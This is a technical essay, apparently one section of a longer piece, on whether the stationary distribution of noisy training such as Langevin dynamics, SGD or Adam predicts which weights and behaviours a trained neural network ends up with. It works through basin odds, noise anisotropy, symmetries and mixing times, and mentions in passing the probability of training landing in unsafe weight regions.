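# Does knowing an optimiser's stationary distribution make learned behaviour predictable?

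## What is a stationary distribution over weights, and what could it predict?

Training a neural network is a random process. Two runs on the same data that use different random numbers end with different weights and sometimes different behaviour. Nobody can work out a run step by step in advance, but a probability distribution over weights can describe how often training would end in each region if it were repeated very many times. For Langevin dynamics, an idealised form of training, this distribution has a short formula from statistical physics. Under some further conditions, the formula matches the Bayesian posterior, which combines prior assumptions about the weights with the evidence in the data.

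The formula interests people who want to predict what training will produce, including some who work on AI safety, because anyone who knew the probability of every region of weights would also know the probability of the regions that behave badly. In *Avoiding Unsafe Sets When Training with Langevin Dynamics*, Oberman (2026) defines a failure region as the set of weights whose behaviour counts as unsafe, and asks how likely training is to place the model inside it. Drawing a conclusion about a real model from the formula takes several steps, and each of them could fail.

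### Weights, loss and random batches

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as w. The loss L(w) measures how badly the network does on the training data, usually as an average over N training examples. The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss.

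An exact gradient requires a pass through all N examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) saves most of that expense by estimating the gradient from a batch of b examples, picked at random afresh for each step:

new w = w − η ĝ(w)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step length, and ĝ(w) is the average gradient over the batch. This estimate is correct on average, though somewhat off at any particular step. Its variance is proportional to 1/b, so smaller batches make training noisier.

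If the learning rate stays constant, the noise never dies away. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) describes how the weights move towards an optimum and then bounce around near it. Each step depends only on the current weights and a fresh random batch, so the sequence of weights is a Markov chain. A Markov chain can have a stationary distribution, which is one that a further step leaves unchanged. If we ran a million copies of the training run, their weights would form a cloud of points in the space of weights. Once the distribution is stationary, the cloud keeps its shape even though every point in it still moves.

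### Langevin dynamics and the Gibbs distribution

For SGD itself the shape of that cloud is hard to calculate. Langevin dynamics is the version of noisy training for which it is easy. The steps become infinitely small, and Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction replaces the batch noise:

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(2T) dB

The left side is the change in the weights over a short time dt. The first term on the right is the pull downhill. In the second, dB is a random kick, independent in each direction and at each moment, with variance dt, and T is the temperature, which sets how strong the noise is relative to the gradient. (Oberman writes the noise strength as σ, so that T = σ²/2.)

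Let p(w, t) be the density of the cloud at the point w and time t. The Fokker–Planck equation describes how the density changes:

∂p/∂t = ∇·(p ∇L + T ∇p)

The left side is the rate at which density builds up at a point. On the right, ∇· is the divergence, which here counts how much probability flows into a small region minus how much flows out. The bracket contains two flows: p ∇L comes from the downhill pull, and T ∇p comes from the noise, which spreads probability from denser regions to sparser ones, as heat spreads through metal.

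A stationary density has ∂p/∂t = 0. The simplest way to get this is for the two flows to cancel at every point:

T ∇p = −p ∇L

Dividing by p and T gives ∇ log p = −∇L/T. Two functions with the same gradient everywhere differ only by a constant, so log p = −L/T + constant, and therefore

p(w) = exp(−L(w)/T) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the total probability equal 1. This is the Gibbs distribution. The derivation needs Z to be finite, so the loss must grow fast enough as the weights become large. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, note that a penalty on large weights takes care of this.

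At temperature 0.01, raising the loss by 0.01 lowers the density by a factor of e, about 2.7. The probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, so the weights need not sit where the loss is lowest. Oberman gives the example of a loss that rises as half the squared distance from a single minimum. At temperature 1, with d weights, nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell about √d from the minimum, which is a distance of 1,000 for a million weights. The density is highest at the minimum, but a small ball around it holds almost no probability because there is much more volume further out.

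*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues, 2025) expresses this compromise with a quantity from thermodynamics, the free energy F = U − TS. U is the average loss under a distribution, T is the temperature, and S is the distribution's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads. The Gibbs distribution at temperature T has the lowest free energy of any distribution. When T is zero, F depends only on the loss, and raising T gives entropy more weight.

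We can define a rough equivalent of temperature for SGD by comparing its noise with that of Langevin dynamics. Suppose the gradients of single examples scatter around their mean with the same variance s² in every direction. One SGD step with learning rate η and batch size b then adds noise of variance η²s²/b, while Langevin dynamics at temperature T adds noise of variance 2Tη over a time η. Equating the two gives T = ηs²/2b. Only the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters, so raising both by the same factor should leave training much as it was. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this by training an image classifier with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, then with a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 640, and the two learning curves were similar.

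### When the Gibbs distribution is a posterior

In Bayesian statistics, the prior is a distribution over weights chosen before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training labels. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, rescaled to sum to 1.

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the likelihood. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, adds λ|w|²/2 to the loss, which is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ, up to a constant. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) adds the two into a single cost C(w), with the cross-entropy summed over all examples. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−C(w)), which is the Gibbs distribution for C at temperature 1. Running Langevin dynamics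 on C at that temperature for long enough produces samples from the exact posterior.

Most training averages the loss over the examples instead of summing it, which changes the temperature that corresponds to the posterior. Dividing the loss by N means dividing the temperature by N as well, so the posterior for a data set of 50,000 images is at T = 0.00002. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) uses an averaged loss and a weight decay of strength γ, which together imply a prior with variance T/γ. In this set-up, lowering the noise without changing the weight decay also narrows the prior.

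This detail separates a cold posterior from a tempered one. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) defines a cold posterior as one in which the likelihood and prior are both raised to the power 1/T, with T below 1, and T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) uses "tempered posterior" for one in which only the likelihood is raised to a power. Cooling Langevin dynamics at fixed weight decay gives a cold posterior. To get a tempered one, the experimenter has to lower the weight decay in proportion to the temperature, which keeps the prior fixed.

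### An algorithm built to sample

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, turned the Langevin equation into a practical method called SGLD. Each step estimates the gradient of the log-posterior from a batch, with the batch's contribution scaled up to represent the full data set. It then multiplies this estimate by ε/2 and adds Gaussian noise of variance ε in every direction. The random choice of batch also contributes noise, which the Langevin equation does not contain, so Welling and Teh shrink the steps to reduce its relative size. The batch noise has variance (ε/2)²V, where V is the variance of the gradient estimate, so its variance falls with the square of the step size, while that of the Gaussian noise falls only in proportion to the step size. For V = 1, the Gaussian noise has 400 times the variance of the batch noise at ε = 0.01, and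 40,000 times at ε = 0.0001. With a fixed batch size, V grows as the square of the number of training examples, so large data sets require very small steps.

The steps have to shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, or the weights might stop before reaching the regions of high probability. SGLD behaves like SGD early in a run and like Langevin dynamics later. Welling and Teh tried it on a model with two parameters and 100 data points, whose posterior has two separate peaks. After 10,000 passes through the data, one example at a time, the samples closely matched the posterior. They note that small steps also have the drawback of slowing exploration.

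SGLD adds noise in order to sample from a known distribution. Ordinary SGD is noisy because it computes gradients on batches, which takes less compute than using the full dataset, and whatever distribution it samples from is a by-product.

### Two basins

To see what the Gibbs distribution predicts, suppose a loss surface has two basins, one wide and one narrow. A basin is a region of weights from which training descends to the same minimum or connected set of minima. The two basins are alike except in ten directions, where the curvature (the second derivative of the loss) is 1 in the wide basin and 4 in the narrow one.

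Near a minimum with curvature h, a move of size x along one direction raises the loss by hx²/2. The Gibbs weight along that direction is exp(−hx²/2T), and the area under this bell curve is √(2πT/h). The wide basin's area divided by the narrow one's is √(4/1) = 2. Each of the ten directions contributes a factor of 2, so if the two minima have equal loss, the wide basin has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the probability of the narrow one. This ratio doesn't depend on the temperature. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) reports the same result for SGD in the long run, where the odds between minima of equal loss depend only on curvature, not on the batch size or learning rate.

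Now suppose the wide basin's minimum is 0.05 higher than the other basin's, and the temperature is 0.01. The higher minimum multiplies the wide basin's relative probability by exp(−0.05/0.01) = e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067. Multiplying this by 1,024 gives 6.9, so the wide basin still holds about seven times as much probability as the other. In a long series of independent samples, about 87 per cent would come from the wide basin, even though the other basin contains better weights.

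The loss gap between the basins looks less decisive when compared with how far noise raises the average loss above the minimum in either basin. Under the Gibbs distribution, each direction adds T/2 to the average loss, whatever its curvature. Ten directions at temperature 0.01 therefore add 0.05, which is as large as the gap.

The odds depend strongly on temperature. At 0.02 they rise to 84 to 1 in favour of the wide basin, at roughly 0.0072 they are even, and at 0.005 the narrow basin is favoured by about 21 to 1. *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (Zhang, Saxe and colleagues, 2018) describes this trade-off between depth and width, and argues that wide but shallow minima can be the best choice when data are scarce. The example is consistent with this. For an averaged loss, the Bayesian posterior for 100 training examples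 has a temperature of 0.01, at which the wide basin is still favoured. With 1,000 examples and the same gap in average loss, the temperature is 0.001 and the penalty becomes e⁻⁵⁰, which no plausible difference in width over ten directions could offset.

Jastrzębski and colleagues give the general rule that the odds are the square root of the ratio of the two Hessian determinants, times an exponential of the loss gap divided by the temperature. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives, and its determinant is the product of the curvatures. The constant in their exponent differs from the one used here, which follows from the Langevin equation above. The rule assumes that each basin is bowl-shaped. Where the curvature in some direction is zero, as it often is in neural networks, the area under the bell curve is infinite, and we need another way to measure volume.

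### Weights, functions and one deployed model

"The distribution" may refer to any of three things. The calculation so far concerns a distribution over weights. Users of a network see only its outputs, which depend on the function that the weights compute. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) use the term "parameter-function map" for the mapping from each setting of the weights to its function, in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*. A distribution over weights induces a distribution over functions, in which the probability of a function is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute it.

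Many settings of the weights produce the same function. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs, and a layer of 40 units can be ordered in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways. Some functions also take up far more of the weight space than others. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, which has 2⁷ = 128 possible input combinations and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They set the weights at random up to ten billion times, without training, and counted how often each function appeared. From a curve fitted to the counts, they estimated that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

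The odds between two basins can therefore differ from the odds between the functions they compute. In the example above, the wide basin was favoured by 6.9 to 1. If the narrow basin were one of twenty equal basins that all compute the same function, and the wide basin were the only one computing its function, the narrow basin's function would be favoured by nearly 3 to 1.

A full Bayesian prediction averages the outputs of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior, whereas a developer who trains a model once and releases it has a single setting of the weights. If networks from the wide basin handle some rare request safely and networks from the narrow basin do not, the distribution implies a chance of about 13 per cent that a training run ends in an unsafe model. The released model will mishandle either all such requests or none, and somebody has to examine it to find out which. The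 amount of harm also depends on how often the request comes up, and a distribution over weights contains no information about that.

### Four links from the formula to behaviour

An argument that starts from the Gibbs distribution and ends with a claim about behaviour relies on four links.

The argument holds only if the optimiser has the distribution it assumes. The Gibbs formula is exact for Langevin dynamics, where the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction and at every point. Smith and Le note that SGD would satisfy the Langevin equation if its gradient noise had these properties, but real batch noise changes with the weights and is stronger in some directions than others. Practical training also lowers the learning rate during a run, so no single temperature applies throughout.

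Training must reach the stationary distribution for the formula to apply. The formula describes the weights after unlimited time, and the mixing time, which is how long a process takes to forget its starting point and come close to that distribution, can be very long. The seven-to-one odds between the basins assume that the weights have had time to cross between them many times. If they haven't, how often runs end in each basin depends mostly on where they began. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that training without noise can stay stuck in a poor local minimum forever, while training with any noise, however faint, eventually escapes. The result may therefore depend on whether the noise is reduced to zero before or after the unlimited wait, and theorems about the posterior assume it is done after.

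The distribution must match how often trained networks compute each function. Researchers can check this directly by training many networks, counting how often each function appears, and comparing the counts with Bayesian predictions. The match might hold even if the earlier links fail, because an optimiser could sample weights in the wrong proportions and still reach each function about as often as predicted. Valle Pérez and colleagues make a similar assumption, that SGD samples the weights with zero training error close to uniformly. The broader claim, often called the volume hypothesis, is that training reaches each low-loss function with probability roughly proportional to the volume of weights that compute it.

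Finally, those functions must agree on inputs unlike the training data. If the network with 128 possible inputs is trained on 64 of them and gets every one right, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 18 billion billion) fit the training data, and each gives a different set of answers on the other 64 inputs. All of these functions have the same loss, so the factor exp(−L/T) cancels when we compare them, and their probabilities depend only on the volume of weights that produces each one, weighted by the prior. Almost all of that volume may belong to functions that agree on the input we want to predict, or it may be divided among functions that give opposite answers there. In the second case, someone could know the distribution exactly and still be unable to predict the next trained network's answer.

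## Does SGD have the stationary distribution that Langevin theory gives it?

SGD can have a Gibbs stationary distribution, but only under conditions that ordinary training rarely meets. Mandt and colleagues derive the distribution of SGD near a minimum by assuming that the gradient noise is Gaussian and that its covariance (variance in each direction and correlations between directions) stays the same as the weights change. They also assume that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is quadratic and curves upwards in every direction.

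Under these assumptions SGD becomes an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which a pull proportional to the distance from the centre competes with constant random kicks. Its stationary distribution is a Gaussian cloud around the minimum. Let H be the Hessian, C the covariance of the batch gradient and Σ the covariance of the weights in the cloud. Then

HΣ + ΣH = ηC

The left side is the rate at which the pull shrinks the cloud, and the right side is the rate at which noise widens it. If the noise has the same variance c in every direction, the solution is Σ = (ηc/2)H⁻¹, which is the Gibbs distribution at temperature ηc/2. So the four assumptions give a Gaussian, but it is a Gibbs distribution only if the noise is also equal in all directions.

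Mandt and colleagues wanted to use SGD as an approximate sampler that needs little compute, by choosing the learning rate that brings its stationary distribution closest to the posterior. In a linear regression on wine-quality data, their predicted covariance closely matched the measured one. Linear regression is an easy case for the theory because its loss is exactly quadratic. Mandt and colleagues limit the theory to the end of training, because its assumptions often fail before the weights settle near a minimum.

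Smith and Le allow the noise covariance to change with the weights, so their equation covers the whole of training. They derive a single noise scale, ηN/b, without solving for the stationary distribution, and predict that the batch size with the best test accuracy grows in proportion to the learning rate. The prediction held over two orders of magnitude in a network with 800 hidden units trained on 1,000 images of digits. Momentum, which adds a fading sum of past gradients to each step, multiplies the noise scale by 1/(1 − m), which is ten at the common setting m = 0.9. These experiments support the idea that one number controls the strength of the noise, but they can't show that the distribution is Gibbs, because any distribution that depends on the same number would give the same scaling.

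### Larger steps widen the cloud

The effect of step size has an exact solution for a single weight with loss hw²/2. Each SGD step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance η²c. In the stationary state, the variance v must reproduce itself:

v = (1 − ηh)²v + η²c

This gives v = ηc/(h(2 − ηh)), which is the Gibbs variance, ηc/(2h), multiplied by 1/(1 − ηh/2). The true variance is about 5 per cent larger than the Gibbs value at ηh = 0.1, twice as large at ηh = 1 and ten times as large at ηh = 1.8. It becomes infinite at ηh = 2.

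*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) derives the exact formula for many weights. In the one-weight case, the formula matched 10,000 simulated runs of 1,000 steps at every stable learning rate. With more than one direction, large steps also change the shape of the distribution. Suppose the curvatures are 1 and 0.1, the noise variance is 1 and the learning rate is 1.8. The Gibbs variances are 0.9 and 9, which would make the distribution much wider in the flat direction. The exact variances are 9 and 9.9, so it is almost round.

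Momentum raises the stability limit, but never beyond ηh = 4. In simulations at ηh = 2.75, Liu and colleagues found that the variance diverged as the momentum coefficient m fell towards 0.375, as their formula predicts. The continuous-time theory predicts no divergence there.

### Batch noise follows the curvature

Smaller steps don't correct the shape of the noise. Batch noise arises because training examples give different gradients, and these gradients tend to differ more in directions where the loss curves steeply. A common approximation therefore sets the noise covariance C equal to aH, where H is the Hessian of the loss and a is a constant. Liu and colleagues call this approximation somewhat crude. It led them to overestimate the variance slightly in a linear regression with batches of 100.

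Putting C = aH into the equation for the cloud gives Σ = (ηa/2)I, where I is the identity matrix. The weights now spread equally far in every direction, regardless of curvature. A direction of curvature 4 therefore adds four times as much to the average loss as a direction of curvature 1, instead of the same amount.

In the earlier example, the wide basin was 1,024 times likelier because the weights spread twice as far along ten directions there as in the narrow one. With curvature-shaped noise they spread equally far in both, so the Gibbs calculation no longer gives the odds. The weights may still be likelier to end up in the wide basin, because noise that is strongest in steep directions helps them leave narrow basins. How much likelier depends on how fast they leave, which volume alone does not determine.

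Measurements confirm that batch noise is very uneven across directions. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, calculated the noise covariance for small image classifiers. Its rank, which counts the directions with appreciable noise, was between 0.3 and 2 per cent of the number of weights. The variances hardly changed between 20 per cent of the way through training and the end, which gives some support to the assumption of constant covariance. However, the noise could have rotated into different directions without changing the variances.

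### A steady cloud can circulate

The derivation of the Gibbs formula assumed that the downhill and spreading flows of probability cancel at every point. A stationary distribution only requires that as much probability enters each small region as leaves it, so probability can still travel in loops, like water in a steadily stirred cup.

The quadratic bowl shows when this happens. Along the axes of the Hessian, with curvatures hᵢ, the covariance of the cloud is

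Σᵢⱼ = ηCᵢⱼ/(hᵢ + hⱼ)

The flows cancel at every point only if hᵢΣᵢⱼ = ηCᵢⱼ/2 for every pair of directions, in both orders. With curvatures of 1 and 4, the left side is ηCᵢⱼ/5 in one order and 4ηCᵢⱼ/5 in the other, and neither equals ηCᵢⱼ/2 unless Cᵢⱼ is zero. Any correlation between the noise in these two directions therefore makes the cloud circulate. Noise that lines up with the axes of the Hessian has no such correlations, so it causes no circulation, even if it is much stronger along some axes than others.

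Chaudhari and Soatto write the stationary density of SGD as exp(−Φ/T), where Φ is a potential that depends on both the loss and the noise. They prove that Φ equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Otherwise, the weights where SGD spends the most time need not be minima of the loss. Their proof assumes that a unique stationary distribution exists and that the circulating force has zero divergence.

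They illustrate this with a two-well potential and an added rotating force that leaves the stationary distribution unchanged. When this force is strong, the weights circle the saddle point between the wells. The rotating force cannot come from the gradient of any loss, so the example shows that the equations permit this motion, but a training run need not produce it.

Chaudhari and Soatto also trained a small network for 100,000 epochs and found slow periodic components in the path of its weights, and correlations over very long times. Slow drift in nearly flat directions would also produce long correlations, so this evidence for loops is weaker than the evidence for uneven noise from their noise measurements.

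### Symmetries give SGD preferences that Langevin dynamics lacks

In many networks, one group of weights can grow while another shrinks without changing the output. In the simplest case, a model multiplies its input by two weights, u and w, and doubling u while halving w leaves the output unchanged. ReLU networks and the attention layers of transformers have the same kind of symmetry. The minima of such networks form valleys of equivalent solutions, which violates the assumption that the loss curves upwards in every direction.

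SGD and Langevin dynamics behave differently along such a valley. Let g be the batch gradient with respect to the product uw. One SGD step changes u by −ηwg and w by −ηug. When we square the new weights and subtract, the cross terms cancel:

new (u² − w²) = (1 − η²g²)(u² − w²)

Small noisy steps therefore always shrink the imbalance between the two weights. If ηg is typically 0.1, less than 1 per cent of the imbalance remains after 500 steps. Langevin noise acts on u and w independently, so it does not shrink the imbalance, and the weights keep wandering further along the valley.

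Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove a general version of this result, in which SGD drifts towards the point where the gradient noise in the two groups of weights is equal. Reducing the noise slows the drift but doesn't change its end point, so we can't treat SGD in the long run as noiseless gradient descent with a small correction.

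All points in the valley compute the same function, so balancing the weights does not by itself change any output. But it conflicts with Valle Pérez and colleagues' assumption that SGD samples the weights with zero training error close to uniformly, because SGD settles at particular points in the valley even though the whole valley counts towards the function's volume.

Other symmetries affect which functions SGD reaches. If two hidden neurons have identical incoming and outgoing weights, every batch gives them the same gradient, so they stay identical. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) use the term "invariant set" for a region that SGD can never leave, and show that noise can draw the weights into one. Near such a set, the noise shrinks in proportion to the weights' distance from it. This tends to reduce the distance. For example, a 50 per cent increase followed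 by a 50 per cent decrease leaves 75 per cent of the original distance.

One worked example uses the loss (θ² − 1)²/4, which has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at zero, with noise of strength ζθ. Close to zero, the gradient raises the logarithm of |θ| at rate 1, while the noise lowers it at rate ζ²/2. If ζ is greater than √2, the stationary distribution concentrates entirely at zero, even though the Gibbs density is lower there than anywhere else between the two minima.

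Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Many layers ended training with large clusters of nearly identical neurons, and higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. Training for longer at a high learning rate also left fewer independent neurons, and it improved test accuracy after the learning rate dropped. Batch size had no similarly simple effect, although learning rate and batch size enter the theory only as a ratio. The clusters are hard to reconcile with a smooth Gibbs density, which gives zero probability to the set of weights where two neurons are exactly identical, because that set has no volume.

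### An equation for finite steps

Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, derive the evolution of the cloud directly from the SGD update, without first replacing it with continuous motion. Let p be the density for a single weight, L′ the average gradient, D the variance of the batch gradient, and ∂ the derivative with respect to the weight. Up to second order in the learning rate, one step changes the density by

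η ∂(L′p) + ½η² ∂²[(D + L′²)p]

The standard Langevin equation includes the D term but not L′². The spread a step causes depends on the average squared gradient, which is the variance plus the square of the mean. Both parts have the same factor η², so there is no general reason to keep one and drop the other.

The missing term can decide whether a stationary distribution exists. In one of their examples, the curvature of the loss varies from batch to batch. Suppose the curvature has mean 1 and variance 3.5, the learning rate is 0.5, and the gradient at the minimum has variance d. Langevin theory, even with the correct batch noise, predicts a stationary distribution with variance 2d. The SGD update multiplies the existing variance by (1 − 0.5)² + 0.5² × 3.5 = 1.125 at every step, before adding any new noise, so the variance grows without limit.

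With many weights, the theory gives different results for steep and nearly flat directions. It relies on several approximations, including that the noise is roughly proportional to curvature. In steep directions, the variance levels off at about the same value whatever the curvature, as in the calculation with C = aH. In nearly flat directions, the variance keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps, so the distribution of the weights does not become stationary. Weight decay would eventually stop this growth, but at a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005 that takes about 1/(0.1 × 0.0005) = 20,000 steps.

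Ignashin and colleagues tested the theory on NanoGPT, a small language model, using a version with 6.6 million weights. They started 50 independent SGD runs from the same trained weights and measured how far the runs spread along the 20 steepest directions. They fitted one constant at a learning rate of 0.001, then predicted the spread at 0.005 and 0.01. The predictions agreed with the measurements, while Langevin theory underestimated the spread by a growing margin as the learning rate rose. This test did not cover the flat directions, where the variance should keep growing. The evidence for those directions comes from a smaller model whose Hessian they could calculate exactly. The theory also assumes that each batch is a fresh draw from the whole training set, whereas most training goes through the data in shuffled order.

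### How much do heavy tails matter?

Ignashin and colleagues summarise work by several groups who have found that gradient noise can have heavy tails, meaning that very large values are far more common than under a Gaussian. These groups replace the theory's Gaussian noise with other random processes.

This may not change the cloud's variance much. Because a training set is finite, a batch gradient at any given weights has finitely many possible values, so its variance is finite. Liu and colleagues' exact covariance formula requires only finite variance, and it worked equally well with non-Gaussian noise. Averaging over a batch also makes the noise more Gaussian. Smith and Le plotted the gradient of one randomly chosen weight just after initialisation. The distribution had two peaks across single images, but a single, slightly skewed peak across batches of 30. This is weak evidence because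 it covers one weight at one moment, and Smith and Le acknowledge that tails may be heavy when gradients are sparse.

Heavy tails in the weights can appear even when the noise at each point is mild. In a linear regression, errors grow as the weight moves away from its best value, and the noise grows with them. Ziyin and colleagues solve the case of one weight and find that far from the best value, the weight's stationary density falls as a power of the distance, much more slowly than a Gaussian does. For inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, their formula has the density falling as the inverse seventh power of the distance when the ratio of learning rate to batch size is 0.1, and as the inverse 52nd power when it is 0.01. The Gibbs formula could therefore be accurate for typical weights but badly underestimate the probability of rare, distant ones. This is a problem for any argument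 that a failure region can be ignored because it lies far out in the tail.

### Testing an ideal-gas description

Another way to test the Gibbs formula is to check whether the laws of thermodynamics hold for trained networks. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025) tests this on networks whose outputs don't change when all their weights are multiplied by the same positive number. Normalisation layers give many modern networks this property, at least in part.

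In such a network the loss gradient always points along the surface of a sphere around the origin, so each gradient step makes the list of weights slightly longer. Weight decay makes it shorter, and the two effects balance at a fixed radius r. If the noise is equally strong in every direction along the sphere, the stationary distribution on it is Gibbs, with temperature

T = √(ηλσ²/2(d − 1))

where λ is the weight decay, σ² the noise variance and d the number of weights. At a fixed learning rate, quadrupling the weight decay doubles the temperature. If weight decay plays the part of pressure and r²/2 that of volume, the equations reproduce the ideal gas law.

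Since real batch noise is uneven, Sadrtdinov and colleagues replace the loss with Chaudhari and Soatto's potential Φ for actual networks, and assume only that the total amount of noise is the same all over the sphere. They trained a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights for a million steps at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The radius matched the prediction except when both settings were large. They also estimated the entropy S of the weights and tested a thermodynamic identity:

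∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log λ = (d − 1)/2

The two sides agreed to within about 3 per cent, but this gives only limited support to the Gibbs formula. The entropy contains the term (d − 1) log r, and r grows as the fourth root of η/λ, so this term alone accounts for the whole right-hand side. The rest of the test only checks whether the spread of directions on the sphere depends on η and λ through their product, which could also hold for many other distributions. The experiment shows that η and λ control the overall spread of the weights in a regular way, but not where on the sphere the weights are, because Φ remains unknown.

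### Adam and AdamW

Most large models are trained with Adam or AdamW instead of plain SGD. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, and adds momentum. AdamW does the same but applies weight decay directly to the weights, without this division.

Liu and colleagues give an approximate stationary covariance for Adam without momentum. For large batches it is η²/4 in every direction, regardless of curvature. We can see why from a single weight with little noise. If the curvature is h and the weight's variance is v, the weight is typically √v from the minimum, where the gradient is about h√v. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, which cancels h. The weight therefore moves by about η at each step and keeps jumping across the minimum, landing about η/2 away on either side, which gives a variance of about η²/4.

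This calculation assumes that the noise vanishes at the minimum. If the noise persists there and is proportional to the curvature h, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck equation gives a different answer for small steps. Adam then in effect divides the learning rate by the standard deviation of the noise, and the variance of the weights falls as 1/√h. This is halfway between plain SGD with the same noise, where the variance doesn't depend on h, and the Gibbs distribution, where it falls as 1/h. Mandt and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, dividing by the noise covariance instead of its square root would produce samples from the exact posterior.

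AdamW departs further from the Bayesian account. Its average step is zero where the gradient of the loss balances the weight decay multiplied by the typical gradient size. Because that size differs between weights, the stationary distribution is not centred on the minimum of the loss plus λ|w|²/2. The effective penalty on each weight depends on its gradients, and therefore on the data, so it can't come from a prior. Sadrtdinov and colleagues leave extending their thermodynamic theory to Adam for future work.

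### When the Gibbs formula is a fair approximation

Within one basin, the Gibbs formula is reasonably accurate if the learning rate η times the largest curvature is below about 0.1, and the noise is nearly equal in every direction and changes little across the region the weights explore. The loss or weight decay must also give every direction some curvature, and the run must last several times 1/(ηh) steps, where h is the smallest curvature.

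A low learning rate satisfies the condition on step size but leaves the noise just as uneven. SGLD's added noise outweighs this unevenness only when the steps are small, and Mandt and colleagues find that with a constant step size, SGLD still produces a stationary distribution that is too wide. Predicting the distribution for ordinary SGD requires measuring the noise as well as the loss, as Ignashin and colleagues did for NanoGPT. An argument that assumes the Gibbs formula therefore applies much better to SGLD with small steps than to SGD or AdamW.

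Even where the formula describes each basin well, the relative probabilities it gives different basins may not apply, because crossing between basins at a small fixed learning rate can take a number of steps exponential in the number of weights. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (Ozgul, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proves this for one class of functions.

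## Does training last long enough to reach it?

Neural network training almost certainly ends before the weights reach a stationary distribution over the whole weight space. The functions that networks compute may settle into a stable distribution much sooner, and experiments on some image classifiers suggest that they do.

Suppose two groups of runs use the same data and settings but start from different weights. The mixing time is roughly how long training must continue before nobody could tell from a run's weights which group it belonged to. It depends on the spectral gap, the rate at which the most persistent trace of the starting point fades. If the gap is ρ, that trace shrinks like exp(−ρt). For Langevin dynamics at temperature T, the gap is the smallest possible value of

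T ∫|∇g|² p dw / ∫g² p dw

where p is the Gibbs density and g can be any function of the weights that averages to zero under p. In a bowl, the gap equals the smallest curvature h, so the trace fades in about 1/h units of time, or 1/(ηh) steps. With two equally likely basins, we can choose a g that is 1 in one basin and −1 in the other. The lower integral is then about 1. The upper one is tiny, because g changes only on the barrier between the basins, where p is very small. The most persistent trace is therefore which basin the run started in.

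### Crossing a barrier

Under the Gibbs distribution at temperature T, the density at the top of a barrier of height B is exp(−B/T) times the density at the bottom of the basin. Because the weights reach the top so rarely, the time to cross grows like exp(B/T). For a barrier of 0.1, this factor is about 22,000 at temperature 0.01 and more than 10⁴³ at 0.001. If the weights need 1,000 steps to move around inside a basin, crossing takes about 22 million steps at the higher temperature and will never happen in practice at the lower one.

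*The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar law for SGD itself, rather than for a continuous-time approximation. The expected number of steps to reach the lowest minimum is about exp(E/η), where η is the learning rate and E depends on the barriers and the noise. The paper tests this on a loss with two weights and three minima, with 500 runs at each learning rate. The average time grew exponentially with 1/η, at close to the predicted rate. The runs started near the middle minimum. Some went straight to the lowest one, while others first fell into the third minimum, on the opposite side, and had to escape it. These detours account for most of the average time, so it can't be predicted from the barriers on the direct route alone.

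The proof requires some noise in every direction at every point. Chaudhari and Soatto found that real batch noise is negligible in most directions. It may therefore never push the weights over some barriers.

### What the convergence theorems require

The best-known guarantee for non-convex losses comes from Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. It covers SGLD and has four main conditions:

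- The gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved.
- Far from the origin, the downhill direction points back towards it. Weight decay ensures this if the slope of the original loss is bounded.
- The variance of the batch gradient grows no faster than the squared length of the weights.
- The starting weights come from a smooth distribution with thin tails, such as a narrow Gaussian.

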